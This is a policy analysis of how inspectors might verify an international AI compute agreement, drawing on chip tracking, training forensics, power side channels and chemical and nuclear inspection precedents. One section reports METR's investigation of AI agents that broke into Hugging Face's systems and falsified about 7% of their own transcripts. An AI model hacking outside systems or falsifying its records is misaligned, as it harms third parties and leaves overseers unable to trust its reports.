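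Even at one check per 10,000 exports, random checks can detect diversion, because the chance of finding a case depends on the number of checks rather than the share of exports checked. If smugglers had diverted 5% of the exports in 2024, 174 random checks would almost certainly have found at least one case, but would have left about 89,000 others undiscovered. BIS tries to pick the riskiest shipments rather than choosing at random, so its results cannot show how common diversion is. In a separate audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS picks those shipments.

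These visits show that a foreign official can enter a Chinese company's premises and look for particular American goods, at least when Beijing agrees. They are weaker evidence that a challenge inspection would work. The 60-day limit is 12 times the chemical treaty's 120 hours, and buyers are under pressure to comply because they want to keep trading. The owner of a secret warehouse who already has all the chips they need would have less to lose by refusing.

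### Registries and location tracking

An export officer starts with a list of what an American company shipped and to whom. The MIRI draft's register of chips would give AI inspectors a similar list for declared sites, but it would have gaps from the start, because a state would be unlikely to register chips it had acquired through smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine American restrictions significantly. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The charges are unproven. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $2.5 billion would buy up to 80,000 of them, most of the number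 at the large example site.

Location tracking for chips would make such gaps easier to notice. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct BIS to require this for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, and senators added a version to their annual defence bill, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

A trusted server can track a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. This method could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Beijing, but not which building in Malaysia held it. A chip with no outside connection would not reply.

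If a thousand registered chips stopped responding in the same month, a state considering a challenge inspection would have a reason to start looking, and inspectors could later compare serial numbers in the warehouse with those of the missing chips. However, Wasil and colleagues warn that owners could alter the hardware or fake its location, and that many advanced chips without such a mechanism are already in use. The American bill also would not cover accelerators that China makes for itself.

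Another American measure would make data-centre owners keep better records of their customers. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies a lot of computing power. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires owners to investigate who their customers are and who controls them. An inspector at such a data centre could ask for those records.

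The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An accelerator at the example sites scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 accelerators, and the small example site would exceed it. The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting its chips between buildings. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, and inspectors would need the right to follow cables between buildings.

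### Sites too small to find

The American threshold is nearly 50 times the draft's limit of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers that together use about 20 kilowatts. With newer chips, an even smaller site would exceed the limit. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so one server with eight of them equals 18 H100s. Such a server is less than half a metre high and uses about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers.

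No satellite could pick out a building with one of these servers in it, and an electricity meter would not reveal the server in a factory that used several megawatts. Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and each country's own police. The police may matter most for the smallest sites, because they can follow up a local tip without an international vote. Relying on them would work against a company hiding servers from its government, but not against a government hiding them from other countries.

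A single small site is not very dangerous. At 40% utilisation, the eight-chip server would need 16 days to reach the level at which monitoring begins and more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The requesting state would be unwise to use one of its 20 annual inspections on such a site unless it expected to find something else there.

Many small sites used together are a bigger problem. If the chips at the small example site were H100s, a state could divide them among 63 buildings with no more than 16 in each. Each building would be within the allowance on its own, but the draft forbids using them together for one job, even over slow connections. Training across ordinary internet links is slow and difficult with present methods, so the state would probably lose much of its computing power, but the split would hamper inspectors more. Even if they knew all 63 addresses, they could visit only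 20 in a year, and at each one they would find a permitted number of chips and an internet connection.

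## What inspectors can establish about past computation

An accusation that a facility was used to train a forbidden model is true only if the chips ran, they were training a model rather than using one, and the training run exceeded a limit. Governments would also want to know what the resulting model can do. Inspectors need different records to answer each of these questions, and an innocent owner could have produced many of the same records.

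| Question | Records that help | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chips run? | Electricity readings, job-scheduler logs, staff rotas | Film rendering, weather forecasting, tests of new machines |
| Did they train a model? | Training code, a series of checkpoints, network records, detailed power readings | Permitted small-scale training, or checkpoints copied from elsewhere |
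| Did the run exceed a limit? | Training data and settings, step counts, logs of the chips used | A large model trained only briefly, or computing time lost to failed jobs |
| What can the model do? | A complete checkpoint, the software to run it, test results | Abilities inherited from a permitted older model |

Inspectors can most easily show that the chips ran. The small example site needs 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At full load, its racks would use about 1,170 megawatt-hours in that time, which should appear in the electricity company's billing records. A job scheduler, the program that assigns work to the accelerators, normally also logs who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. But a film studio could use as much electricity, so the bills would not prove that the site was used for AI, and an administrator can edit the scheduler's logs.

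Unlike inference, training changes a model's weights. The chips process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change, exchange results, update the weights and repeat. A series of checkpoints whose weights gradually change is therefore good evidence that somebody trained a model, though not necessarily at the inspected site. A file of the running averages that training software uses to calculate updates is also good evidence, because inference doesn't use them. The number format is a poor clue, because developers have trained large models in 8-bit arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the format is unlikely to separate training from inference reliably.

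The size of a run is harder to establish. For a standard language model,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Inspectors can count the weights in a checkpoint but not the tokens (words or parts of words) the model was trained on, so they cannot calculate the training computation from the checkpoint alone. For each token, the model uses about two operations per weight to process it, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which brings the total to about six. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 100 billion tokens and 6 × 10^24 on 10 trillion, but the checkpoint would be the same size in both cases.

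Some checkpoints also record how many steps the training had completed. If the checkpoint showed 400,000 steps and the code showed four million tokens per step, the run would have used 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's limit. If each step had actually used 5% more tokens, the run would have been illegal. The owner could have altered both the checkpoint and the code.

To test what the model can do, inspectors would need a complete checkpoint and a computer large enough to run it. Strong results would be evidence of capability, but poor ones might only mean that the inspectors had asked the wrong questions or received a weakened copy. The draft limits computation, so inspectors could establish a violation without testing the model. A developer could also train an alarmingly capable model without exceeding the limit.

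### What staff can add

Technicians may remember things that the files no longer show. A night-shift engineer would probably know whether one job had occupied the whole hall for weeks, because a single broken chip can stop such a job and somebody has to restart it. Inspectors could ask the engineer and the storage administrator separately when the last big failure happened, then compare their answers with the scheduler's log.

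Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well the people involved can lie. Even honest staff at a hosting company may not know what a customer computed, and two honest people can disagree about a date. An employee may also say little if an official of the inspected state is in the room. Interviews are probably most valuable when they lead to something inspectors can check, such as a backup drive in another office.

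The IAEA draws its conclusions by comparing a state's reports, the data inspectors collect and information from other sources, as Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Inspectors of AI facilities could do the same, but two records are independent evidence only if different people control them. One administrator could forge both a scheduler log and the checkpoints on the same storage system, but forging the electricity company's readings to match would require help from outside the facility.

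### Shavit's fingerprints

Inspectors could establish much more about past computation if the chips had kept their own records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University proposed a way for chips to do this. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work and copy that part to the owner's storage. It would also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The chip would keep this fingerprint of the model, or send it to a server the inspectors trust, so that the owner could not change it. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

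The developer would keep a training record containing the data in the order it was used, the settings and regular checkpoints. When inspectors read a fingerprint from a chip, the developer would have to provide the matching weights and the record of the training run that produced them.

To test whether the record was genuine, inspectors would then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the earlier one and see whether they got the later one. The result would not match exactly, because small hardware differences build up, so the two sides would need to agree on a tolerance. Shavit proposes doing this on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, to protect the developer's data.

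Repeating part of a run takes much less computation than repeating all of it, but it can still take days. Suppose the trusted cluster has 100 accelerators like those at the example sites, and the record of a 10^24 FLOP run consists of 1,000 equal segments. Repeating ten segments would take 69 hours, which fits into the 84 hours of a chemical inspection. If the developer had forged a tenth of the segments, and repeating a forged segment always exposed it, repeating ten random segments would expose at least one forgery about 65% of the time. Repeating thirty would raise this to 96%, but would take nearly nine days.

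The number of chips to examine depends on the size of the site. A fingerprint proves a violation only if the run had already passed the limit when the chip saved it, so Shavit designs the sample to catch runs of at least twice the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the illegal second half of such a run would occupy at least 386 accelerators for 30 days, assuming they worked at full speed. If each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average, it would have a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time. A random chip at the large example site would therefore hold incriminating evidence with a probability of 386 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95 = 0.37%. For a 90% chance of finding such a chip, inspectors would have to examine

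ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00367) ≈ 627 chips

At the small example site, the same 386 accelerators would be more than a third of the total, and six chips would be enough.

Weight fingerprinting must be set up before an accusation. A chip can fingerprint only the weights in its memory at the time, so the software has to be running during training. The developer must also have kept a record of the training. If inspectors copied a chip's memory at a warehouse without these preparations, they would have part of a model but no record to compare it with. Shavit notes that they could not then tell whether it came from a large training run or a small one.

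The scheme has unsolved problems even at a prepared site. Other researchers have forged training records that passed an earlier version of the test. A developer hiding a violation would have the advantage of knowing the true run, and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. It could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would counter this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known method. He also suggests that chips log a hash of the data and settings before training begins. It is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during training.

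### Telling training from inference

Shavit also found no straightforward way to determine whether a chip was training a model or doing unrelated work, such as simulating the climate. Research published in 2026 has made progress on this, mostly by measuring power consumption.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training with a meter on the power supply to a whole facility. Training alternates about once a second between heavy computation and an exchange of results, so the power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. The method follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In the paper's model, inference has no such steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

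*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes measurements much closer to the chip. A probe recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Rahman and Tajdari instead used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including temperature and memory use.

| Method | Tested on | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
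| Facility power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of training detected from five minutes of data, with 1% false alarms | Best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of such runs were caught within a day |
| Probe on one chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% of training caught for three of four disguises |
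| The chip's own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |

Even a low rate of false alarms can mislead inspectors when violations are rare. Suppose one job in 100 is secret training. Among 1,000 jobs, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about ten secret training jobs and 30 others. An alarm would therefore be a reason to look at a job's files, but not proof of a violation.

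The facility meter seems best suited to inspecting a hostile owner's site because inspectors could control it themselves. In small-scale training experiments, the most effective disguise against it also raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, and other computing work with a similar rhythm also sets off their detector. Rahman and Tajdari's method fails if the owner can falsify the chip's readings, so it would need protection built into the hardware.

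All three methods also need measurements from the time of the run. The facility method requires at least two readings a second. Electricity companies commonly record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, which would average out the rhythm of about a thousand training steps or more. Ordinary electricity records could therefore show that the warehouse had been busy last month, but not that it had been used for training.

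Inspectors waiting outside might still detect ongoing training if the inspected state let them clamp a meter around the main power cable. No existing inspection rule provides for this, and the owner could avoid detection by stopping the run.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Network taps, devices that copy what passes through a cable, could identify the model and the data at a prepared site, which power readings cannot do. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, would place them on the links into and out of groups of accelerators. The taps would send only hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stored the data. Inspectors could later choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching data into isolated computers at the site. These computers would repeat the work and report whether the results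 agreed.

An owner who could not produce the matching data would fail the test. A mismatch would be more ambiguous, because a software fault or a cosmic ray can also change a number. The draft leaves open how the two governments would decide whether a mismatch was an error or cheating.

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because accelerators round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The draft reports an exact reproduction of the calculations of a model with four billion weights, but this was a proof of concept for inference with a fairly small model. To repeat a computation, inspectors would need to know the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the owner divided the work among the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together.

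Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred accelerators can serve a chatbot's users with little outside traffic, so taps at the group's boundary would capture the requests and answers. In a large training run, chips across the whole cluster exchange huge amounts of data over very fast internal links. Taps would have to surround the cluster or sample those links, and engineers are still testing whether they can reliably split the light signals in them. A comment under *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests starting with inference and relying on later audits of finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready.

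Repeating the declared work would not reveal work that the owner had left out. Baker and colleagues propose also checking that the declared work adds up to the total expected from the hardware. The small example site could perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If its verified records accounted for only 2.0 × 10^24, the missing 1.1 × 10^24 would be enough for a forbidden run. But if the chips had averaged about 26% utilisation, nothing would be missing. Inspectors would need good measurements of the site's normal utilisation before they could treat the gap as evidence.

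The complete tap system exists only as a design. The goal is equipment that could be installed in weeks or months, which would be fast for an international agreement but far too slow for a team with 84 hours.

### A checkpoint in an unprepared warehouse

If inspectors found a checkpoint with 100 billion weights on a drive in the warehouse, they would know that somebody had trained a model, but not whether the training happened there, since someone could have copied the file onto the drive within minutes.

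The date of training would also be uncertain. Anyone with control of the computer can change a file's date, and copying may change it by accident. The model's knowledge could set an earliest date for some of the training. If it reliably described an event in September, some of its training must have happened after that event. But that later training could have been a brief update to a model that somebody had trained legally before the agreement.

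If inspectors also found the training data and settings, they could repeat some segments of the training, as in Shavit's scheme. A good match would make it likely that the record described a real run, and inspectors could then estimate the run's size with the formula above. An exact match might also indicate which type of chip was used, because different chips round differently. It would not identify the building, because thousands of identical chips exist elsewhere.

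Inspectors would look for evidence linking the run to the warehouse. A log might list the serial numbers of the chips used, which inspectors could compare with those in the racks. Electricity records might show a sharp rise in use on the day the run began, according to the log, and drops whenever the log recorded a failure. If an engineer independently remembered the same failures, an innocent explanation would become much less plausible. If the owner had deleted the log, inspectors would have evidence that the building had been busy and a file of unknown origin, but nothing to connect the two.

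### METR's six days at OpenAI

An investigation at OpenAI gives an idea of what outsiders can reconstruct when a developer has kept its records and cooperates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another research group, then investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work and how complete their evidence was.

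The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. They used these to piece together which agents started the main projects, how the attack developed and what reasoning led agents to join it.

The researchers could test for missing records because they had two overlapping collections. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then added a broader set after METR raised concerns about completeness. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. An inspector at an AI facility could similarly choose 100 jobs from a scheduler log and ask for the files each had produced.

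Some of the evidence was false or missing. Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small and easy to spot. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI lost an earlier set of messages when it replaced the affected software after a security problem. As far as the investigation shows, the company was not trying to hide anything from inspectors.

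The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. Before the work began, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require complete transcripts, staff interviews, automated searches of the training data and the ability to run all the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

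The researchers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took time to notice. They used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on an OpenAI model, copies of which had taken part in the attack, and METR lists this as a limitation. Governments in a treaty dispute would be unlikely to accept an analysis by the accused side's model, so inspectors would have to bring a model they trusted and run it without an outside connection.

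METR investigated what the agents had done over several days, relying mainly on the agents' own words. Nobody asked it to establish how much computation had gone into training a model, or whether OpenAI had trained another model without mentioning it.

### What a visit cannot show

If an owner has deleted the only copies of a run's files and overwritten the drives, even expert inspectors cannot recover the files. They may be able to prove the deletion, for instance from a gap in numbered log entries, but the gap could look the same whether the run was permitted or forbidden.

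A visit to one building also cannot account for computation in another. A developer could perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the warehouse, move the checkpoint abroad and perform another 6 × 10^23 there. The total would exceed the draft's limit, although the run recorded at each site would be below it. Inspectors might notice that the checkpoint in the warehouse was unfinished, or that the local run had started from a partly trained model. They would then need access to the other site to calculate the total.

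Inspectors will find it hardest to show that no prohibited research took place, because researchers could have worked on laptops in another city without using the facility's accelerators.

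## Unused rights, refusals and inconclusive findings

Since inspectors may find so little, a government that suspects a violation must consider whether an inspection is worth requesting. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. By the time of Tucker's workshop in 2002, five years after the treaty took effect, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at the Guantanamo Bay base, but neither the United States nor Cuba had asked for inspectors.

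No state had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request is publicly known since. Accusations of violations have continued. In November 2026, the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. As a next step, it called for an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible rather than a challenge inspection.

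### Why governments have not asked

One reason the right goes unused is that a request can expose intelligence sources. The treaty requires only a "concern", and the requesting state need not reveal where its information came from. But inspectors need precise information to search well, and the experts at Tucker's workshop expected anything shown to the Executive Council to leak. They advised governments to rely on press reports and other open material where they could. At the imagined warehouse, the best tip might come from the electrician who wired the room and knows that the racks are behind a false wall. If nobody else could have revealed this, inspectors would expose the electrician by going straight to the wall.

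A government may also fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. Tucker mentions this risk but gives no example, and it is hard to test because governments rarely admit to this fear. The risk would probably matter more for AI than for chemical weapons, since a government with no nerve agents to hide may still have data centres that hold military and commercial secrets.

The fear of an empty result seems well founded. The workshop's experts thought that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that held filled chemical munitions, because refusing would harm it less than being caught. They expected inspectors to find a "whiff of cordite" at most. An accuser could therefore use up its intelligence and goodwill on an inspection, and the accused could then claim that the result had cleared it. The experts recommended announcing from the start that the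 inspection was meant to clarify a concern, and that a lack of proof would not establish compliance.

Governments have also had other ways to investigate. Over the past decade the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain to deal with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. This is the best-documented explanation for why challenge inspections have gone unused, but only a partial one. A country that has been attacked will invite inspectors in, but the negotiators created challenge inspections to deal with secret factories, and a country that has one will not invite inspectors.

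Gade, a former OPCW chief inspector, argues in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013) that the absence of challenge inspection requests reflects trust between the members. This is hard to reconcile with the accusations they have made against each other, and Gade himself mentions that some members have violated the treaty.

Disuse has also made it harder to request the first inspection. By 2002 the workshop's experts no longer considered challenge inspections a normal part of the treaty, though they would have liked to see one or two a year. Many countries would take a request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face", but such talks would alert a violator, who could then clear the site. Some experts wanted to make inspections easier to request, but they also recognised that a request without a real basis could damage the treaty as much as making no requests at all.

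Practical preparations are also incomplete. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW which airports or ports its inspectors could use, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies. The organisation warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. Governments might have filled them sooner if inspection teams had arrived every year.

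### Whether an unused right still deters

The right to inspect may have prevented violations even though no one has used it. A government considering a secret nerve agent plant would have known that inspectors could demand entry to any building in the country, and it may have dropped the plan. Outsiders would never hear of such a decision. The absence of requests doesn't show whether the right deterred anyone, because there would be no requests if every member had complied or if potential accusers had been afraid to make one.

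Deterrence depends on what a potential violator expects. Suppose it believes it has a 20% chance of being inspected in any year and that inspectors would detect its violation 60% of the time. It would then put its risk of being caught at 12% a year, or 47% over five years. If it believes, after decades in which the right went unused, that the yearly chance of an inspection is 1%, the five-year risk falls to 3%. The right probably deterred more in 1997 than it does now, and deterrence under an AI agreement could decline similarly if its members never requested an inspection.

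### Inspections triggered by data

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let some inspections start without an accusation. They argue that governments have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. Under their proposed AI treaty, a monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and any readings operators volunteered. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to reveal a source or offend an ally by requesting one. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, a suspected government could not use its seat on the Council to stop the inspection.

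The proposal leaves open how sensitive the trigger should be, and false alarms make this a hard choice. Take again a country with 200 buildings that could hold the small example site, one of which does. Suppose the network checks every building once a week and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. That makes

199 × 0.01 ≈ 2 false alarms a week

so the 20 inspections a year that the MIRI draft allows would be gone in ten weeks. To last the year, the network could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent building in 500 each week. More frequent checks make this worse. The power-meter method that Kimpson and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 1% on five-minute recordings. If each recording counted separately, an innocent data centre would set off nearly three alarms a day.

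The network could instead require two separate kinds of data, such as power use and chip purchases, to look suspicious in the same week. If each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent buildings and their errors were unrelated, there would be about one false alarm a year. But the network would also miss more violations. Suppose each kind of data flags a guilty building in half of all weeks. During the four weeks that the small site needs for a forbidden run, there is a 94% chance that one kind alone would flag it, but only a 68% chance that both would flag it in the same week. The errors may also be related, since a company that opens a legitimate data centre buys chips and uses more power at the same time.

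A hostile state would also try to fool the network. It could run its chips slowly enough to stay below the trigger, or set off alarms at empty buildings to use up the inspections. It would also control much of its own electricity data and would be unlikely to provide readings from a secret site. Great powers could still protect their allies by negotiating a less sensitive trigger into the treaty.

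As a compromise, an alarm could trigger a milder step than an inspection, such as requiring the operator to preserve data and explain the anomaly within a day. International staff could then request an inspection if the explanation was inadequate. This would give the operator some warning, but it would avoid sending 30 people to investigate a false alarm, such as one caused by a new cold store.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

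In North Korea, the IAEA's own staff noticed an anomaly and asked for access. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's analysis of plutonium and nuclear waste from the country's declared programme suggested that there was more plutonium than North Korea had reported. Two undeclared sites seemed to be connected with storing nuclear waste.

The waste mattered because its volume would indicate how much plutonium North Korea had made. Hans Blix, then the IAEA director general, said that making larger quantities could produce many thousands of cubic metres of waste. His officials had seen one of the sites, a building, in September 1992. That autumn, somebody covered and landscaped the other site.

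At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, Blix first asked to visit both sites under an earlier North Korean invitation. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection. North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the sites, according to the United Nations record of the dispute.

The agency's Board of Governors passed resolutions on 25 February and 18 March calling on North Korea to cooperate. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to accept inspections. The withdrawal would take effect after three months. The Board noted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993) that North Korea had given no positive response by the end of March. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance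 and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

A week later the IAEA offered to discuss arrangements that would protect any military aspects of the two sites. The UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution on 11 May that imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect, but did not open the sites. According to Hansard (1994), a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing access the following January, while it discussed routine inspections of its declared sites. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Blix's successor told the Board in February 2003, ten years after the request, that North Korea had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993.

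The refusal established that North Korea had broken its duty to give access. It also left the IAEA unable to verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, as the agency reported to the Security Council. The Board could reach both conclusions without knowing what was at the sites. The refusal did not show how much plutonium North Korea had made or whether the sites held any waste. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test makes an innocent explanation look less likely, but it does not show what the sites contained in 1993.

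An AI agreement could copy the part that worked by making refusal itself a violation. The Council could then respond to a locked warehouse without first proving what was inside. It would still not know whether the warehouse held a hundred accelerators or ten thousand, or how far a training run had progressed.

### How much a result should change anyone's mind

A clean inspection and a refusal are both inconclusive, but each is still evidence. The following example uses invented probabilities to show roughly how strong that evidence is. In it, 1,000 states face accusations like the one against the warehouse, and 100 are guilty and 900 are innocent. Inspectors detect 60% of violations and never report one that does not exist.

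If every state admits the inspectors, they catch 60 of the guilty states and report nothing against the other 40 or the 900 innocent ones. After a clean result, the chance that the accused is guilty is therefore

40 ÷ (40 + 900) = 4.3%

Now suppose that states may refuse, and that 80% of guilty states and 30% of innocent ones do. Then 80 guilty states and 270 innocent ones refuse, so a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 10% to 80 ÷ 350 = 22.9%. Most of the states that refuse would still be innocent. The table shows how both results depend on the assumptions.

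| Result | Guilty states | Innocent states | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result, 60% of violations detected | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |
| Clean result, 30% detected | 70 | 900 | 7.2% |
| Clean result, 10% detected | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
| Refusal, when 30% of innocent states refuse | 80 | 270 | 22.9% |
| Refusal, when 5% of innocent states refuse | 80 | 45 | 64.0% |

Delay makes a clean result weaker evidence of compliance because inspectors become less likely to detect a violation. Suppose inspectors who enter within 24 hours detect 60% of violations, but those who enter after 120 hours detect only 30% because technicians have deleted so many files. If they found no violation, their reports would be the same, but the remaining chance of guilt would be 4.3% after the fast inspection and 7.2% after the slow one. If they arrived so late that they could detect only one violation in ten,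 the visit would hardly be worth making. A slow inspection may even do harm if governments trust its clean result as much as they would trust one from a fast inspection.

The last row suggests that managed access would make a refusal look much more suspicious, because innocent states would have less reason to refuse if they could protect their secrets. The IAEA's offer to North Korea could have had this effect if it had come with the original request, since North Korea could not then have pleaded military secrecy so easily if it still refused.

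The example is too simple because it treats the decision to admit inspectors as unrelated to what they would find. On the assumptions above, only 20 guilty states and 630 innocent ones would admit inspectors, so consent alone would lower the chance of guilt to 3.1%. But those 20 guilty states would probably be the ones that had removed evidence most thoroughly. If inspectors caught 60% of them, a clean result would leave a 1.3% chance of guilt, but if they caught only 10%, it would leave 2.8%. A guilty state that knew consent would lower suspicion would have a good reason to wipe its disks and then admit inspectors.

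Assuming that inspectors never report a false violation is also optimistic, because many records of past computation have innocent explanations. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation at 5% of innocent sites, they would accuse 45 innocent states as well as the 60 guilty ones they caught, so only 57% of their accusations would be correct.

Governments would also start with different levels of suspicion. An accuser that put the chance of guilt at 50% before the inspection would lower it to 29% after a clean result, while a neutral government that started at 10% would lower it to about 4%. Both could reason correctly from the same report and still disagree about whether the matter was closed.

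### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that agreed on the probability might disagree about whether it was low enough. That was one difficulty in the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year, though the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. As Daley notes in War on the Rocks, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited some of the doubtful sites. Each visit would also have given them a chance to spy.

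Seismology could not have settled the argument, as a hypothetical example shows. If there were 50 tremors of uncertain origin in a year and one was a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 14% chance. If intelligence had narrowed the list to ten, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Scientists could calculate these chances and improve them with better instruments, but they could not say whether a 30% chance of catching a test was enough to deter one, or whether another 40 percentage points were worth four more visits by possible spies. Those were political judgments that only the two governments could make.

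An AI agreement's cap of 20 inspections a year and its 24-hour deadline implicitly reflect the same choice. A government might accept a 4% chance that another country had trained one forbidden model if it expected to catch the next attempt, but it might reject the same risk if it believed that a single model could give its rival a permanent advantage. Daley observes that better monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

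### After the report

The chemical inspectors' final report, due within 30 days, must describe both what the team found and how much access the inspected state gave. Tucker's experts expected it to be a few hundred pages long. The inspected state may comment on the draft, but the team does not have to accept its changes. The Director-General then sends the final report to every member and passes on the views of the two states in the dispute. Confidential information stays in a restricted annex.

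The Executive Council judges the case. According to Gade, it considers whether a violation has occurred, whether the request fell within the treaty, and whether the requesting state abused its right. The requesting and inspected states may both take part in this review. A requesting state found to have abused the right may have to pay some of the inspection's costs. The Council must review the inspection report as soon as it arrives, but the treaty sets no deadline for its decision, even though it sets deadlines in hours for the steps before inspectors enter.

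The Council can order measures to correct a violation and recommend further action to the conference of all members, which can suspend a member's rights or send a grave case to the United Nations. Syria is the main example of a suspension, although it did not follow a challenge inspection. In April 2021, after prolonged non-compliance, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The suspension did not make Assad's government comply. The members had restored Syria's rights by October 2026, according to the British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (FCDO). By then a new government was helping to destroy the old government's remaining chemical weapons.

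The MIRI draft's protective actions go much further, up to an attack on the site in some circumstances. Scher and colleagues also mention visa bans, and suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to attract members. A violator could presumably lose that access. But an accused member of the Council could veto the finding against itself. Under the agreement Daley imagines, the two countries would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They would then have less to argue about after an inspection, though they could still dispute whether the breach had occurred.

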